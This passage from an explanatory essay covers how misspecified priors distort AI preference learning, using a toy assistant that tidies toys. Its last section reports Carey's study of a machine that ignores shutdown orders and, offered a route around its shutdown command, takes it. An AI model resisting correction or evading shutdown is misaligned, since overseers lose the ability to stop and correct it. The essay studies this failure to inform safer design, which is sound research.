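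Other work shows why more feedback may not help. In *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026), errors in the learner's model of the world add to the error in the reward, separately from the error due to limited data. *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences* (2026) finds that the unavoidable loss grows with the total gap between people's answers and their true preferences. *Murphys Laws of AI Alignment* (2025) studies feedback that misleads only in certain situations. The difficulty depends on how common those situations are, how strong the bias is and how much the possible rewards differ.

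Training a system on a wrong reward can enlarge the error. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) treats the learned reward as a mixture of what people really accept and an irrelevant feature that their ratings happened to favour. Training a system to score highly on this reward selects for both. In one simple example, this training lowers the share of answers that people would truly accept, even though the reward had seemed to predict acceptance well.

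### People who are less alike than assumed

Learning from earlier tasks can make a learner worse at a new one than if it had started from scratch. Machine-learning researchers call this negative transfer. In a hierarchical learner, it can harm performance on a minority of tasks while average performance improves.

Suppose 90 homes in a town want four toys left out at night and ten want fourteen. The average is five, with a standard deviation of three. The count on a single evening varies around a home's real wish with the same standard deviation. An assistant that knows these figures but assumes one bell curve describes all the homes will therefore give equal weight to a family's first evening and to the town average. It will estimate 4.5 for a majority home where it counts four toys, but 9.5 for a minority home where it counts fourteen, and there it will put away four or five toys that the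 family wanted left out.

| Homes | Typical error using one evening alone | Typical error after pooling |
|---|---|---|
| 90 that want four toys left out | 3.0 | 1.6 |
| 10 that want fourteen left out | 3.0 | 4.7 |
| All 100 | 3.0 | 2.1 |

Pooling reduces the average error across the town by almost a third but raises the minority's error by more than half, so a designer who checks only the average will miss this harm. More evenings reduce the harm but don't remove it. After nine evenings, the minority's typical error is 1.3 toys with pooling, compared with 1.0 without.

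A top-level prior that exaggerates how similar people are makes this much worse. If it fixes the spread between homes at one toy, the assistant gives the family's own evening a weight of one tenth and estimates 5.9 toys for a home where it has just counted 14.

A learner that allowed for two kinds of home would do far better with that count. It would put the probability that the family belonged to the minority at about 97%, and would estimate 13.7. But this improvement depends on sorting the family into the right group. If the same family left out only nine toys that evening, the learner would put that probability at just 10% and estimate five.

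Assuming too little similarity also hurts performance. Simchowitz and colleagues simulated tasks with six actions, split into two sets of three, where rewards within each set tended to rise and fall together. One learner used earlier tasks to learn the average reward of each action but always treated the actions as unrelated. It beat a learner with a fixed wrong prior but levelled off well below one that also learned how the actions were related. That third learner came close to matching a learner given the correct prior, but only after exploring 5,000 tasks.

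### Making the prior broader

The simplest remedy is a prior that rules out less. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) simulated robots that inferred what a person wanted from the person's orders. Some robots' models left out features of an action that the person cared about, and others included irrelevant ones. The robots with extra features still learned to choose as well as possible, but those with missing features could do worse than a robot that followed every order.

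Designers can also use heavy-tailed distributions, which give more probability to extreme values than a bell curve does. Jewson describes the usual method of replacing the bell curve for the data with such a distribution, so that one odd observation has less influence. A birthday party that leaves 40 toys on the floor would then barely affect the assistant's estimate. Heavy tails in the prior for families instead reduce how much the estimate for an unusual family is pulled toward the average. Where the designer puts the heavier tail therefore determines whether the assistant attributes a strange count to an odd evening or an odd family.

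This remedy assumes that the broader prior contains the truth, that the learner will get enough evidence to find it, and that the designers know what counts as broad. Gelman also tried a third supposedly neutral prior on the eight schools, and it distorted the results even more, although it would look the flattest of the three on a plot against the logarithm of the spread.

### Checking predictions

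The assistant that was a million to one in favour of games had good reason to doubt its conclusion. Under that hypothesis, the parents should have left the track out on about 40 of the 50 evenings, and the chance of their doing so on 30 or fewer was about one in a thousand. Bayes' rule compares hypotheses only with one another, so it did not reveal this poor fit. A separate check of predictions against new observations would have exposed the problem.

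Gelman recommends treating any neutral prior as provisional, and adding information to it if the conclusions make no sense. Jewson describes sensitivity analysis, in which the analyst repeats the calculation with slightly different models and checks whether the results change much. But the models may have different parameters, which makes their results hard to compare.

*Brittleness of Bayesian Inference Under Finite Information in a Continuous World* (2013) points out that such tests can show that a model is wrong but never that it is right. They also detect errors about values only if those errors lead to wrong predictions. A model that assumes people choose what they like would pass every such test on the mirrored population, whose members choose what they dislike. In the experiments by Shah and colleagues, the learner that predicted behaviour best had learned almost nothing about what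 people wanted. The new observations also have to cover the conditions that matter. A language model fine-tuned on insecure code may look normal in a test of its coding style but misbehave in conversation.

### Leaving room for "none of these"

A learner can build the check into its beliefs by reserving some probability for the possibility that all its hypotheses are wrong. Suppose the assistant sets this probability at 1% and assumes that, if they are all wrong, the track is equally likely to be in or out on any evening. After the same 50 evenings, the probability rises to 58%, and after 100 evenings in the same proportion it reaches 99%.

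*Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) applies a similar idea to a robot arm. In the paper's example, a person pushes the arm down to keep a cup near the table, but none of the robot's hypotheses about what people care about includes distance from the table. An ordinary learner would look for the hypothesis that best explains the push, however poorly, and change its behaviour to match. The paper's learner also estimates how well the person's actions fit each hypothesis. If none fits well, it learns little from the push.

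The method works only if the real reason makes the person's behaviour look odd. If the grandfather stayed on 75% of evenings, the games hypothesis would predict his choices better than a coin toss, and the assistant would become increasingly certain of it. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge this limit and expect it to matter more as hypothesis spaces grow richer, because some hypothesis in a rich space can usually explain any one action as a good choice with a little noise. Broadening the prior, as other researchers recommend, can therefore make it harder to notice that something is still missing. Bobu and colleagues think only plentiful, varied human input would expose the gap.

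A robot can know that all its hypotheses are wrong without knowing the right one. In *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026), the robot uses this diagnosis to work out which features the person's demonstrations left unclear, then asks the person to choose between behaviours that would clarify them. Someone must still have already given the robot those features.

### Learning less from each observation

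Tempered updating weakens the evidence by raising it to a power w between zero and one:

odds after the evidence = odds before × (ratio of the probabilities of the evidence)ʷ

This makes sense if observations are less independent than the model assumes. Suppose the family tends to leave the track in the same place for five evenings at a time. Fifty evenings then amount to about ten separate observations, so w should be about 0.2. That lowers the odds in favour of games from 1,000,000:1 to about 16:1.

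In this example, tempering delays the mistake but does not prevent it. After 250 evenings the assistant again favours games by a million to one, because the power changes how quickly it becomes certain, not which of its two hypotheses fits the data better. Tempering can do more for some richer models, and *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* proposes learning the power from the data so that the learner stops favouring bad hypotheses.

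Someone still has to choose the power or the method for setting it. Jewson notes that a single power cannot in general correct the uncertainty about every parameter. *Statistical Guarantees for Data-driven Posterior Tempering* (2026) describes an attempt to pick the power that gives the best predictions, which had no meaningful effect once there was plenty of data. Tempering also wastes good evidence when the model is right. With w at 0.5, a learner that could identify the one-colour rule from ten bags would need twenty.

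### Will the machine accept correction?

People who see the assistant going wrong can tell it so, but if it treats this as evidence, its earlier mistakes affect how much that evidence counts. Suppose the assistant puts the odds at a million to one in favour of games and believes that parents are wrong about their own reasons 1% of the time. When a parent says that the games are not the point, the odds drop by a factor of 99. They are still more than 10,000 to 1, so the assistant concludes that the parent is mistaken.

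Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, shows that the same thing can happen with an order to shut down. In his example, a machine can take a safe action worth 1 or a risky one worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is either 0 or 1, so the risky action is worth either 2 or −50. The person knows θ, but the machine considers both values equally likely. In one case in ten, a programming error turns the minus sign into a plus. The faulty machine then calculates that the risky action is worth 2 or 54, both more than 1, and takes it whatever the person recommends.

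A shutdown instruction does not stop this machine, which treats the instruction as information about θ and calculates that continuing is better for either value of θ. The disaster happens in 5% of cases and lowers the score by 2.5 points on average, enough to make using the machine worse than not using it. Carey adds that a wrong prior could cause the same failure. Earlier theorems had shown that a machine uncertain about values has a reason to accept shutdown, but they assumed that its beliefs about those values were correct.

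*Human Control* (2023) lists conditions under which a learner of this kind shuts down when it should. Among other conditions, the learner must know everything the person has observed, and the person must never ask for an unnecessary shutdown. These are hard to meet when the person is a tired parent, who may ask for a shutdown that isn't needed or may have seen something in the next room that the learner doesn't know about.

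Milli and colleagues found a way for a machine to detect when it should be more obedient. At first it follows every order and, after each one, calculates what it would have done if that order were its only evidence. A learner with a rich enough model can almost always find preferences that make a single order the best choice. If the machine often can't find such preferences, its model probably leaves out something the person cares about, and it should keep obeying. In their simulations, a trial period of ten orders improved results when the model was missing features and did almost no harm in the long run when it wasn't.

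Like other checks, that test can miss a wrong model, since the model may still be able to explain every order. Insisting on obedience also has a drawback. When people make mistakes, a machine with a correct model of them does better if it can sometimes decline an order.

Carey also considers a machine with a shutdown command that operates outside its reasoning about values. In his example, this restores a good result, averaging 0.9 points. Designers must get one small component right, which they can test far more thoroughly than an entire prior. But the faulty machine still has no incentive to keep that component working. When Carey gave it a route around the place where the command could stop it, it took that route.
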